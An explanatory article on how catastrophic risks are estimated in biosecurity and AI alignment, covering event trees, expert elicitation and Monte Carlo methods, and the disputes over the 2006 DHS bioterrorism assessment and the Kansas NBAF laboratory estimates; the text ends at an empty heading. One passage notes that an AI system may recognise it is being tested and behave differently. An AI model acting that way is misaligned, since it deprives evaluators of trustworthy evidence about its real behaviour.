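# Risk assessment in biosecurity and AI alignment: how the estimates are made and how governments use them

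## What a catastrophic risk estimate consists of

A risk assessment is an estimate of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops against dangerous organisms, officials use these estimates to decide which attacks to prepare for, where laboratories may be built and which experiments to fund. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, companies and regulators have begun to use them to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Both fields deal with very large, very rare harms, some of which have never happened. Assessors therefore have few past cases to count, and they base most of the estimate on partial data, models and judgement. A decision maker who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much it depends on each.

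### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The most widely used definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each set of answers gives a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list of these sets. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario, produces a curve that shows, for any level of harm, the chance of harm at least that great.

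Expected harm reduces the list of scenarios to one number, the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its harm. Over a year, a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Kaplan and Garrick thought the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates two such plainly different situations. They are right that the number omits this difference. Still, someone with a fixed budget has to rank unlike risks somehow, and expected harm is a defensible way to do it as long as they also consider the risk curve.

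The analyst may also be unsure of the curve itself. Even when a coin is known to be fair, the next toss is subject to chance uncertainty, which no amount of study can remove. If the coin may be bent, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because the observer does not know how often it lands heads, and more tosses would reduce this. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted a family of curves, which could show, for example, that the analyst is 90% confident that harm of a given size occurs no more often than once in a thousand years.

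The width of that uncertainty affects the estimate. If an assessor thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of that average comes from the higher probability. Reporting 1 in 10,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, as the typical value would understate the expected harm about fivefold.

A decision rule then connects the estimate to an action. Under an unusually precise rule in American aviation regulation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents this rule as a model to follow. Many assessments do not produce an estimate this exact to compare with a rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk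 management standards also allow qualitative and semi-quantitative measures, such as "low" and "high" or a score from one to five.

### Event trees

An event tree divides an accident or attack into successive steps, with a probability on each branch. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale application of the two methods, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

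In an invented example, a laboratory has a spill on average once in ten years. One spill in fifty infects a worker, one infected worker in five goes home before anyone notices, and one such case in four starts an outbreak. The yearly frequency of an outbreak is then 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. If an outbreak would kill 5,000 people, the expected harm is 0.5 deaths a year.

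Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. The "one in four" is the chance of an outbreak given that a worker has gone home infected, and it may differ a good deal from the chance of an outbreak after some other event. For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of people who might try, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities in the tree, and the damage per success.

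A tree covers only the scenarios somebody put on it. Critics raised this against the Reactor Safety Study, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios. Any such event that had already happened would be listed under its own name, so the evidence about "other" is always that it has not happened yet. An analyst can use that evidence to calculate a limit on how often it happens. This reply is sound, but the limit is much looser when the record is short. A thousand plant-years without an unforeseen disaster rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above roughly 3 in 1,000 a year, while ten years rule out only rates above about 3 in 10. For a new technology, the "other" entry can therefore be larger than all the other entries combined.

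### Where the inputs come from

When a hazard has a long record, analysts can estimate its frequency by counting past events. US flood maps are based on many historical river measurements, and officials can later check them against the floods that occur in each zone. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) contrasts this with terrorism, for which historical data are scarce.

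When an event has a short record, the analyst can turn to a reference class, a set of past events used to estimate how often a similar event will occur. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly. The analyst makes a starting estimate from engineering knowledge and the experience of similar plants, then revises it to reflect the plant's own history, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In the simplest version, the analyst would pool two shutdowns in twenty years at similar plants with none in ten years at this one, which gives two in thirty years, or one every fifteen. The result depends on which plants the analyst counts as similar, and Bayes' theorem does not determine that. Analysts can also use models where other data are missing, for instance to simulate how far a disease would spread once it had escaped.

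When neither records nor models can provide an estimate, assessors use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists. Murray and colleagues, who work on AI-assisted cyberattacks, use a version in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them. The organisers then combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between those bounds. Asking for the bounds is meant to reduce overconfidence. The procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

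Murray and colleagues ran one small check on whether expert review of their baseline figures would catch errors. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the accompanying reasoning, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is some reassurance that review catches gross errors, but the check involved only one reviewer and tells us little about whether the nine unaltered figures were correct. Jackson and colleagues report a more basic difficulty: experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no prior data to calibrate on, which is when assessors most need elicitation. The National Research Council argues that careful, well-documented estimates are still valuable when data are scarce, provided they include their uncertainties. That seems right, if only because officials who refuse to estimate still have to decide, and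 will then rely on an unwritten estimate.

### What Monte Carlo simulation adds

Elicitation gives the analyst a range of probabilities for each branch of the tree. Suppose there are five steps, and the chance of passing each is between 3% and 30%. Multiplying the lowest values gives about 1 in 41 million and multiplying the highest gives about 1 in 400, but neither figure is much use on its own.

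Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, runs the tree with those values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can read an average, a median and a 95th percentile from the resulting distribution. The analyst can also see which input's uncertainty widens the distribution most, and so where further research would be useful.

The meaning of the distribution depends on what the analyst chose to vary. In Murray and colleagues' model, the randomness represents only epistemic uncertainty about the inputs, not chance variation from year to year. They acknowledge that this probably understates the total risk where a few extreme events dominate the harm. Using an outer loop for uncertainty about the inputs and an inner loop for chance would separate the two but make the model more complicated.

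Drawing from the inputs ten thousand times does not make them more accurate. If they are guesses, the result is still a guess, even if it forms a smooth curve. If the simulation draws the five inputs separately, high values will usually offset low ones and the output will cluster towards the middle. This is legitimate only if the errors in the inputs are independent. An expert who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about all of them, so Murray and colleagues take all the inputs for any one draw from the same expert.

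### When one cause runs through every step

The same problem arises in the events themselves as well as in the experts' judgments, and in the events it can distort an estimate far more. For example, an attack might have five steps, and records might show that 10% of those who try any given step succeed at it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

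Suppose instead that the people who try are of two sorts. One in ten is competent and passes each step with probability 0.82. The rest pass each step with probability 0.02. The overall chance at any single step is unchanged:

0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10

The chance of passing all five is now

0.1 × 0.82⁵ + 0.9 × 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.037

or about 3.7%, some 3,700 times the first answer. Nothing about the individual steps has changed. The difference is that passing the first step is evidence of competence. Someone who has done so is competent with probability 0.82, and the chance of passing the second step is therefore about 68%. By the third step it is about 82%. The event tree is not at fault here, because it asks for conditional probabilities, and the first calculation supplied unconditional ones.

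Assuming that the steps are independent also leads analysts to misjudge defences. Suppose a safeguard stops every unskilled attacker at every step but has no effect on skilled ones. The average pass rate at each step falls from 10% to 8.2%, and an analyst who assumes independence will report that the risk has dropped by 63%. The true risk has hardly changed, because almost all of it came from the skilled attackers.

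Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume independence, and they call the assumption "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others, so the system itself is a common cause. A model can include the common cause, for instance as a variable for the attacker's skill on which all the later steps depend. Diagrams that do this are called Bayesian networks. But the number of pairs of inputs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to forty-five with ten, and there are seldom data on any of them. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to keep models small. The example also suggests a simpler precaution, which is to ask first whether any single fact would make every step easier, and to model that fact.

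### Accidents, attackers and AI systems

This section has so far treated probabilities as fixed while the analyst measures them, which is a fair approximation for many accidents. How fast a pipe corrodes does not depend on which other pipe the operator has just reinforced, and the number of breaks in the last decade helps predict the number in the next.

Human attackers react to defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing. A simple model treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. In practice attackers learn from their failures, so the model underestimates the chance that one attempt eventually succeeds. A defence can also send attackers towards another target or discourage them from trying. A fixed probability on a branch therefore implicitly assumes a particular defence,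 and goes out of date when that defence changes. The US government's bioterrorism model, an event tree of 17 stages with inputs drawn largely from experts, needed probabilities for attackers' choices like these.

Assessors treat an AI system either as a tool that an attacker could use or as a possible source of harm itself. To assess it as a tool, researchers use controlled trials to try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the system than with what they already had. Assessing it as a source of harm is difficult because the system, unlike a pipe or a flood, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness). That possibility makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how the system will behave in use.

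### Assessment, management and misuse

Risk management means choosing and carrying out measures that reduce a risk. It needs a risk assessment, but also things no assessment contains, chiefly costs, benefits and a view of how much risk is tolerable. Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available option, so a sensible person would reject even a small risk if the same benefit could be had more safely. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much risk is tolerable. Two governments could therefore agree on an estimate and still make different decisions without either being in error.

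In practice, it is easy to mix risk assessment with risk management. The US Congress made an open management decision when it guaranteed every state a minimum share of certain homeland security grants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which distributed the money, had to score risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It set vulnerability at 1.0 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. Since threat also carried little weight, the National Research Council concluded that the formula came close to using population as a stand-in for risk. An assessment this crude is forgivable if the assessor admits its limits.

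People can misuse a result by claiming more than was measured. A high score on a biology test shows that an AI system has a capability, but reporting the score as a probability of attack ignores the attacker, the materials and the defences. People can also understate the risk. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), warns policymakers against assuming either that impressive outputs translate into real-world capability or that today's obstacles will last. Jackson and colleagues add that a model covering only a few scenarios may give a lower bound on the risk, which makes it a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

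An estimate can also mislead if its units or uncertainty are left out. "One in 100,000" means little unless the reader knows whether it is per attempt, per year or per laboratory. If it is per attempt and there are a thousand attempts a year, the annual risk is about 1%. Similarly, a central estimate given without the upper end of its range leaves the reader unaware of how high the risk could be.

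The last form is choosing assumptions to fit a decision already made. It is the hardest to prove from outside, because every assessment needs assumptions and an honest analyst may pick a convenient one when nothing better is available. The useful evidence is whether the assessor wrote down the assumption before knowing the answer, and whether they showed how the answer changes when they use a reasonable critic's figure.

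## The 2006 US bioterrorism risk assessment

In April 2004 a White House order on biodefence, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The results were to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) reason that no government can protect every community against every threat, so officials need to find the greatest risks and reduce them efficiently.

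DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, and finished the first assessment in 2006. It also asked the National Research Council to review the method. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Council advised officials not to base decisions on the model until DHS corrected its faults. DHS accepted many of the detailed suggestions but rejected that advice. Because DHS classified the assessment and released only parts of it, most of what outsiders know about it comes from this dispute.

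### How the model ranked 28 agents

The model covered 28 biological agents, 27 of them natural and one engineered. Its event tree followed an attack through 17 stages, from a group's decision to begin it to its detection by the authorities. Twelve stages were choices by the attackers, such as which target to attack and which agent to use. The other five were chances for the authorities to stop or notice the attack. With up to 28 branches at a stage, the tree could have more than a billion paths, so Battelle solved it for one agent at a time.

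Experts gave a probability for each branch, and sometimes a range around it. Analysts turned each answer into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew 500 sets of branch probabilities, so each agent had 500 versions of the tree.

Separate models estimated how many people would die on each path where the attack succeeded. They simulated how many people an attack would expose, how far a contagious disease would spread and how much treatment would help. For each of the 500 versions of an agent's tree, the computer calculated the expected deaths over all the paths. These totals gave an average and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each agent. DHS then weighted each agent's results by the probability that attackers would choose it, and divided all the results by the sum of the 28 agents' average risks.

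The weighting strongly affected an agent's rank, and DHS calculated it in an odd way. According to briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the Council, intelligence experts scored how likely terrorists were to choose each agent, and Battelle scored the agents on characteristics such as lethality. The model raised the first score to the power 0.6 and the second to the power 0.4, then multiplied the results. If the intelligence experts thought one agent was four times as likely to be chosen as another and Battelle scored the two equally, the formula made the first only 2.3 times as likely.

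Washburn (2008), an operations researcher who reviewed the work for the Council, objects to this in *Review of BTRA Modeling* (BTRA stands for Bioterrorism Risk Assessment). An expert who already knew how lethal an agent was would have allowed for it, and the formula would then adjust for lethality a second time. He thinks DHS should use the experts' probabilities as the experts meant them. That seems right, since Battelle could have shown the experts any relevant information they lacked before they answered.

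### What the normalised ranking left out

The last step, dividing by the total, is called normalisation. If attackers choose agent *i* with probability pᵢ, and its use would then cause cᵢ expected deaths, the reported risk is

rᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₂₈c₂₈)

Suppose there were only three agents, with invented figures of 600, 300 and 100 expected deaths. The assessment would report each agent's share of the total, which is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The National Research Council asked what would happen if the country installed cheap detectors, taught people to shelter and improved quarantine, and these measures cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds. The three agents would then account for 200, 100 and 33 expected deaths, but the assessment would still report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

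An agent's share can also change even if the agent is no more or less dangerous than before. If a vaccine halves deaths from the first agent to 300, the second agent's share rises from 30% to 43%. An official who compared the two reports might conclude that the second agent had become a bigger threat.

In its technical review of the National Research Council's draft, DHS (2008) replied that it had explained the calculation at the committee's first meeting and in the assessment itself. It said it had prepared the ranking for the staff of the White House Homeland Security Council, who wanted relative risk and had said they were satisfied. DHS added that Stephen Pollock, a member of the review committee, had helped it improve the relative measure, and that anyone who wanted absolute figures could get them at the "push of a button" by leaving out the division.

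DHS has a good case that this was a flaw in the presentation and not in the underlying model. But the assessment omitted the total used to normalise the results, so readers could not recover the original figures. Secrecy does not explain the omission, since the normalised results were classified too. The customers' satisfaction is also weaker evidence than DHS supposed. Officials can use a relative ranking to decide which agent to study first, but not to judge whether biodefence deserves more money than some other programme or whether last year's spending did any good.

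A ranking of single agents can mislead even when it is used as a guide to priorities. Suppose that five contagious agents each carry 4% of the risk and one non-contagious agent carries 15%. The non-contagious agent ranks first, but a measure that worked against all five contagious agents would address 20% of the risk. Washburn feared that the ranking would hide the value of such measures because most of the contagious agents ranked low individually.

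### Attackers who respond to defences

The Council's most important objection was that the model treated attackers' choices, which they made at twelve stages, as chance events with probabilities that experts had set in advance. If scientists discovered that an agent was far less deadly than they had thought, or if the government built a defence against it, the consequence estimates would change, but the estimated probability that attackers would choose it would not.

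An invented example shows how this can change a decision. Attackers can use route A, which kills 1,000 people if undefended, or route B, which kills 800 if undefended. Experts think attackers will choose A 80% of the time. The government can afford one of three measures: a strong defence of A, a strong defence of B, or a general measure that reduces deaths by 40% on both routes.

| Measure | Deaths by route A | Deaths by route B | Expected deaths if attackers keep to 80% and 20% | Deaths if attackers choose the worse route |
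|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Defend A | 100 | 800 | 240 | 800 |
| Defend B | 1,000 | 100 | 820 | 1,000 |
| General measure | 600 | 480 | 576 | 600 |

With fixed probabilities, defending A is easily the best choice and appears to prevent three-quarters of the deaths. But attackers who see the defence and switch to B still kill 800 people, and the general measure works best against them.

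Parnell and colleagues, all members of the Council's committee, illustrate this point with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts asked beforehand would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to it using airliners. Multiplying the two would have produced a tiny number, and officials would have dismissed the risk. But the attackers chose the plan that best served their aims, rather than choosing at random.

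This example is less persuasive than the table. Any one detailed plan looks improbable in advance, even in a good model, and an event tree is supposed to add up the probabilities of all the plans before anyone judges the total. Fixed probabilities are a problem because they stay the same when a defence changes the attackers' options.

### The Council's alternatives

The National Research Council proposed three kinds of model in which the analyst calculates the attackers' choices. The simplest was a decision tree. The analyst keeps most of the event tree but assumes that terrorists always choose the branch with the highest expected damage. Uncertain events, such as whether the authorities intercept a shipment, still have probabilities. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree to find the attackers' best plan. When the government adds a defence, the analyst changes the probabilities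 it affects and solves the tree again.

The next, attacker-defender optimisation, chooses the defences as well. It has three steps: the government buys a set of defences within its budget, the attackers observe them and choose the most damaging attack they can afford, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. If *d* is the set of defences, *a* the attack and *m* the response afterwards, the problem is

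min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m*: damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)

The example above has no later response, so the calculation is to find the highest death toll for each measure and choose the measure for which it is lowest, which is the general measure, at 600 deaths.

Game theory also lets each side allow for what the other may do. In the version the Council described, the analyst treats the cost of each pairing of attack and defence as uncertain, and the solution gives the probabilities of the attackers' actions. Game theory was the least developed of the three methods. The Council did not know how long a problem of realistic size would take to compute, and the available version could not yet choose a whole portfolio of defences.

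The Council conceded that each of the three might be inadequate alone. It also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, as an inexpensive way to find what the defenders had overlooked, though this would not show how to divide a budget.

### The case for keeping probabilities

DHS denied ignoring the fact that attackers are intelligent. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions and had considered the likely consequences. The weighting formula partly supports this, since greater lethality raised an agent's chance of selection. The Council therefore overstated its case when it wrote that the probabilities of terrorist decisions were independent of the consequences. But the probabilities still described only attackers facing the defences of 2006, and the model could not revise them when the defences changed.

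DHS made a stronger case against the alternatives. A model in which attackers always choose the most damaging plan assumes that they know which plan that is. After a decade of work on consequence models, the US government could not always predict the results of a biological attack, and terrorists would know less. They may also have aims other than killing as many people as possible. A realistic model would therefore need an estimate of the damage attackers expect to do, which is even harder to discover than what they have done.

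The Council's answer to part of this was that if attackers want something other than the most deaths, the defender does better than the model predicts, so the result is a cautious upper limit. An upper limit is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can lead to bad spending decisions. Suppose that in the table a fraction *f* of attackers notice the defence and choose the deadlier route, while the rest choose as before. Defending A then leads to 240(1 − *f*) + 800*f* expected deaths, and the general measure to 576(1 − *f*) + 600*f*. The two are equal when *f* is about 0.63. Below that, the fixed-probability model leads to the better choice, and above it the Council's model does. Neither side estimated how often attackers adapt in this way, though the choice of defence in an example like this depends on it.

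DHS also commissioned a note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who defended probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows and assumes. An assessor can estimate the probabilities of attack from present defences and intelligence, then estimate them again when a new defence is added. They cited earlier work on missile attacks against airliners, which used decision trees to account for the deterrent effect of countermeasures.

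This answers the objection in principle, but the 2006 model needed thousands of probabilities, and officials comparing twenty possible defences would have to ask the experts twenty times what attackers would do. For comparing that many defences, a model that calculates the attackers' response has a clear advantage, even if its account of their motives is crude. If officials are considering only one or two defences, fresh estimates from experts may well be better.

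Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these alone and wanted other methods added. DHS cited the poll as evidence that the Council had overreached. But the specialists were answering a general question and may not have known the 2006 model, so DHS could still have used a sound method badly.

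DHS and the Council disagreed less about using probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism than their language suggests. DHS quoted the Council's draft as calling the method, as used in the 2006 model, "the wrong framework", but the Council recommended exploring other models "in addition to" event trees. Bennett, who had managed the 2006 assessment, co-wrote *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which likewise suggests that game theory and other tools may help with intelligent adversaries.

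### Consequence models and missing data

Among the consequence models, the Council mainly criticised those for contagious disease. These divide a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered groups, and calculate how many people move from one group to the next each day. A detailed version needs a value for every rate of movement, including how quickly the authorities would react. Parnell and colleagues write that no data existed for many of these values, for any agent on the list, so the modellers had to make broad assumptions. The output then looked much more precise than it was.

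DHS replied that the Council had reviewed the wrong model. The February 2007 presentation that the Council criticised described plans for the 2008 assessment. In 2006, DHS had used the type of model the Council reviewed for only the six contagious agents, and a different one for the other 22. It had taken the disease data from more than 2,800 articles and had government health experts check them. DHS also complained that the Council had barely looked at its models of contaminated air, food and water.

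If DHS's account is accurate, and it does give specific dates and documents, the Council's objection cannot discredit the results for the 22 other agents, though it may still apply to the contagious ones. Even when there are many articles on an agent, they may lack data on the quantities that matter most, as smallpox modelling shows. After 2001, several prominent groups modelled a smallpox attack. They had good records of past epidemics but disagreed for years about which response would be sufficient, mainly because of their assumptions about when patients become infectious and how fast health officials would act. A model that states those two assumptions clearly is more useful to officials than one that lists them among dozens of others.

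### How wide the ranges should be

The Council also thought that DHS had wasted effort by giving each branch a distribution of probabilities instead of a single one. If a branch is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 30%, attackers take it 20% of the time on average, and the expected deaths are the same whether the model uses both values or just the average. DHS answered that if it had used only averages, officials would have taken a ranking of the agents from 1 to 28 at face value. The ranges allowed DHS to say which agents really differed and to sort them into tiers.

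That is a good reason to show uncertainty, but DHS's description of its procedure shows that its ranges were less informative than they looked. The experts rarely supplied enough information to set a range. When they didn't, the analysts made the range as wide as they could while keeping a single peak in the probability distribution. The width therefore often came from a modelling convention, and officials could learn little from it about how unsure the experts were.

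The Council's shortcut also has a limitation, since it works only if the errors at different stages are independent. Washburn noted that the shortcut was exact for the 2006 model, which drew the probabilities at different stages independently. It would understate the risk in a more realistic model where a group that was better than expected at one step was also better at the rest, like the skilled attackers in the earlier example.

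The ranges on the main chart also showed only uncertainty about the branch probabilities. They left out chance variation in outcomes, which matters most for contagious diseases because one release may infect a handful of people and another may start an epidemic. Washburn considered the ranges too narrow for an official who wanted to guard against the worst outcomes. DHS says the full assessment did contain risk curves of the kind Kaplan and Garrick recommended, and that its results chapter opened with a set of them. An official who read only the ranking chart would not have seen these curves.

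### The repeat-attack error

One stage of the tree allowed a group that had succeeded once to strike again. Suppose that each further attack succeeds with probability *p* and that the first failure ends the series. The chance of exactly *n* further successes is pⁿ(1 − p), and the average number is p/(1 − p). Adding the first attack gives an expected total of

1 + p/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p)

The 2006 assessment printed a different formula, 1 + p/(1 + p)². This is wrong, because if *p* is 1, no attack fails and the expected number of attacks is infinite, but the formula gives 1.25. After the committee pointed this out, Battelle supplied a worked example in 2007 that used 1 + p/(1 − p)², which is also wrong. At *p* = 0.9, the correct answer is 10 attacks, but the printed formula gives 1.25 and the later one gives 91. The Council warned of errors of an order of magnitude in either direction, though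 it said it had chosen 0.9 only to illustrate the point.

DHS says that the printed formula was a typing error that was never used in any calculation, and that the 2006 model had used the second formula all along. The average value of *p* in the model was 0.64 for attacks prepared in the United States and 0.56 for those prepared abroad.

| *p* | Formula used in 2006 | Correct number of attacks | Overstatement |
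|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 times |
| 0.64 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 times |
| 0.90 | 91 | 10 | 9.1 times |

The model's estimate of the absolute risk from groups that attack repeatedly was therefore about twice as high as it should have been, a much smaller error than the Council's example suggests.

DHS went further and said that the mistake had no effect on the published results, because it inflated every agent's risk equally and normalisation cancelled it. This is exactly true only if every agent was equally likely to be used by groups that attack repeatedly. In the 2006 tree, the chance of repeated attacks depended on the type of group. The type of group also influenced the choice of target, which in turn influenced the choice of agent, so the inflation may have varied somewhat between agents. At the average values DHS reported, the variation could not have been much more than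 twofold, which is unlikely to have made much difference to a ranking plotted on a logarithmic scale. The defence also shows a weakness of normalisation, which hides an error common to all agents for the same reason that it hides a threefold fall in deaths.

DHS and the Council also disagreed about how to count a series of attacks. DHS treated three successful attacks as three separate events, while the Council wanted the model to add up the deaths from the whole series. Both methods give the same expected number of deaths, but they give different chances of a very large loss. Three attacks that each kill 1,000 people would never appear on DHS's risk curve as a loss of 3,000. The Council's method is more useful for a government worried about catastrophe.

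### What officials did with the assessments

The National Research Council became more critical during the review. According to DHS, the Council's interim report of early 2007 called the method adequate but incomplete, and DHS wanted to know what had changed. The interim report said that the assessment had not reached the committee in time. DHS says its records show that copies went to the chairman, another member and the Council's headquarters in October 2006. Both statements could be true if the interim report was nearly finished by then. DHS is right that the committee already knew about the normalisation and the treatment of attackers. This makes the change of tone hard to explain, but it does not invalidate the later objections.

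DHS went ahead with a second assessment in 2008. For this one, DHS asked intelligence analysts directly how many attacks a group would complete, added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture, and adopted the measure of relative risk that Pollock had helped to design. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would alter the Council's findings. This is plausible for the main objection, since DHS had postponed work on alternative models of the attackers until the 2009 financial year. Washburn agreed that the method was not yet as rigorous as the 2004 directive required, but called the 2006 work "a remarkable accomplishment" for the time available.

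A second directive, in 2007, required DHS to combine biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats in a single assessment by June 2008 and to update it at least every two years. The bioterrorism model became part of this larger series of assessments, although the Council had advised DHS to correct the model before extending it to other weapons.

The assessments' influence on spending on drugs and vaccines is hard to establish. The 2006 assessment separately ranked agents for the development of drugs and vaccines, based on the expected deaths from each agent and the effectiveness of existing treatments. This ranking did not consider how close researchers were to a better treatment, so an agent could rank highly even if more funding was unlikely to produce one soon. The White House staff told the committee that the relative rankings were useful, but that does not show that the rankings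 changed any particular purchase.

Purchases also depended on another kind of assessment. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the government could use a dedicated fund to buy a new countermeasure only after DHS had found that the agent was a material threat. To support these findings, DHS studied agents one at a time and estimated how many people would be exposed in plausible attack scenarios with severe consequences. The studies did not estimate the probability of an attack. Buyers needed the exposure estimates to decide how many doses to order, and the normalised ranking did not include them.

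## Two estimates for one animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

DHS also had to estimate the risk of accidents at a laboratory it planned to build, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas. NBAF is meant to replace an ageing centre on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, where government scientists studied foreign animal diseases. The main concern was foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The United States has been free of it since 1929, and since 1937 the government has not allowed research on the live virus on the mainland. NBAF would bring the virus to a university campus with about 10% of the country's cattle within 200 miles.

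DHS assessed the laboratory's risk in 2010 and again in 2012. It excluded terrorism both times, so it did not have to predict what attackers would do. Even so, the chance of disaster implied by its estimates fell from around 70% to about 0.11%.

### How Congress withheld the money

DHS chose the Kansas site from six finalists in January 2009. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected to the methods DHS had used to judge whether the work would be safe on the mainland. According to the National Research Council, Congress responded in the 2010 appropriations act for DHS by requiring a risk assessment specific to the Kansas site and an independent evaluation by the Council. DHS could not commit construction money until the evaluation was complete.

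The Council found the first assessment "not entirely adequate or valid", and Congress attached new conditions to the 2011 construction money. DHS had to finish half of the design and submit a revised assessment that addressed the reviewers' criticisms. The revision had to quantify the foot-and-mouth risk over the laboratory's expected 50-year life and cover both plans for responding to an escape and the risks from the most dangerous pathogens NBAF would hold. The Council then had four months to review it.

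Neither act set a maximum acceptable risk, as the aviation rule does, and neither required the reviewers to approve the assessment. The 2010 act released the money once the evaluation was complete, whatever it concluded. Under the 2011 act, DHS could start spending once it had met the design condition and submitted the revised assessment, even if the Council had not yet reviewed it. The revision was supposed to address the earlier criticisms, but the act did not say who would decide whether it had.

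### The 2010 estimate

DHS considered four ways the virus might escape: through the air, in liquid waste, in solid waste, and on objects such as clothing that carry infection (fomites). It concluded that NBAF posed an "extremely low risk" compared with the chance of the virus entering the country in some other way. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, published in 2010, rejected this conclusion because DHS had never estimated the chance of the virus entering in other ways.

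DHS had also failed to add up the risk over the laboratory's lifetime. On its own figures, the chance that escaped virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory was nearly 70% over 50 years. That corresponds to about 2.4% a year, since

1 − (1 − 0.024)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

An outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion. This range does not account for the probability of an outbreak.

The Council thought that both the probability and the cost could be significantly higher. DHS had overlooked the daily washing of animal pens, which would put much more virus into the air and strain the filters. It had also overlooked the veterinary clinics next door, which treat large numbers of sick animals. Its outbreak model covered only cattle and pigs in seven states. DHS assumed that officials could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day, which the Council did not believe. If they culled fewer, the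 disease would spread further and cost more. The Council nevertheless considered the models broadly appropriate and called the assessment a first step, which DHS had completed in a remarkably short time.

### What the two figures measure

DHS delivered the revised assessment in February 2012. The figures in the two assessments do not measure quite the same thing.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
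|---|---|---|
| Event | Escaped virus causes an infection outside the laboratory | Virus escapes by accident |
| Main scope | The two riskiest scenarios: virus leaving on fomites, and on workers without respirators | 142 events, including earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 (calculated from the 70%) | About 1 in 46,000 |

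An escape does not always cause an infection, so if DHS had reported the chance of an infection in 2012, the figure would have been 0.11% or lower. The difference in endpoints therefore cannot explain the gap between the estimates, because comparing the same endpoint would leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

The two estimates were so far apart that an official could reasonably reject the site on the first and accept it on the second. If an outbreak costs $9 billion to $50 billion, a 70% chance of one implies an expected loss of roughly $6 billion to $35 billion over 50 years, many times the $1.14 billion that the laboratory was then expected to cost. At 0.11%, the expected loss is $10 million to $55 million, even if every escape starts an outbreak.

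The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) accepts that some of the fall in estimated risk may have been real, the result of a more complete design. But the Council also found that DHS had used "questionable and inappropriate assumptions" that made the risk look lower than it was.

### Human error and respirators

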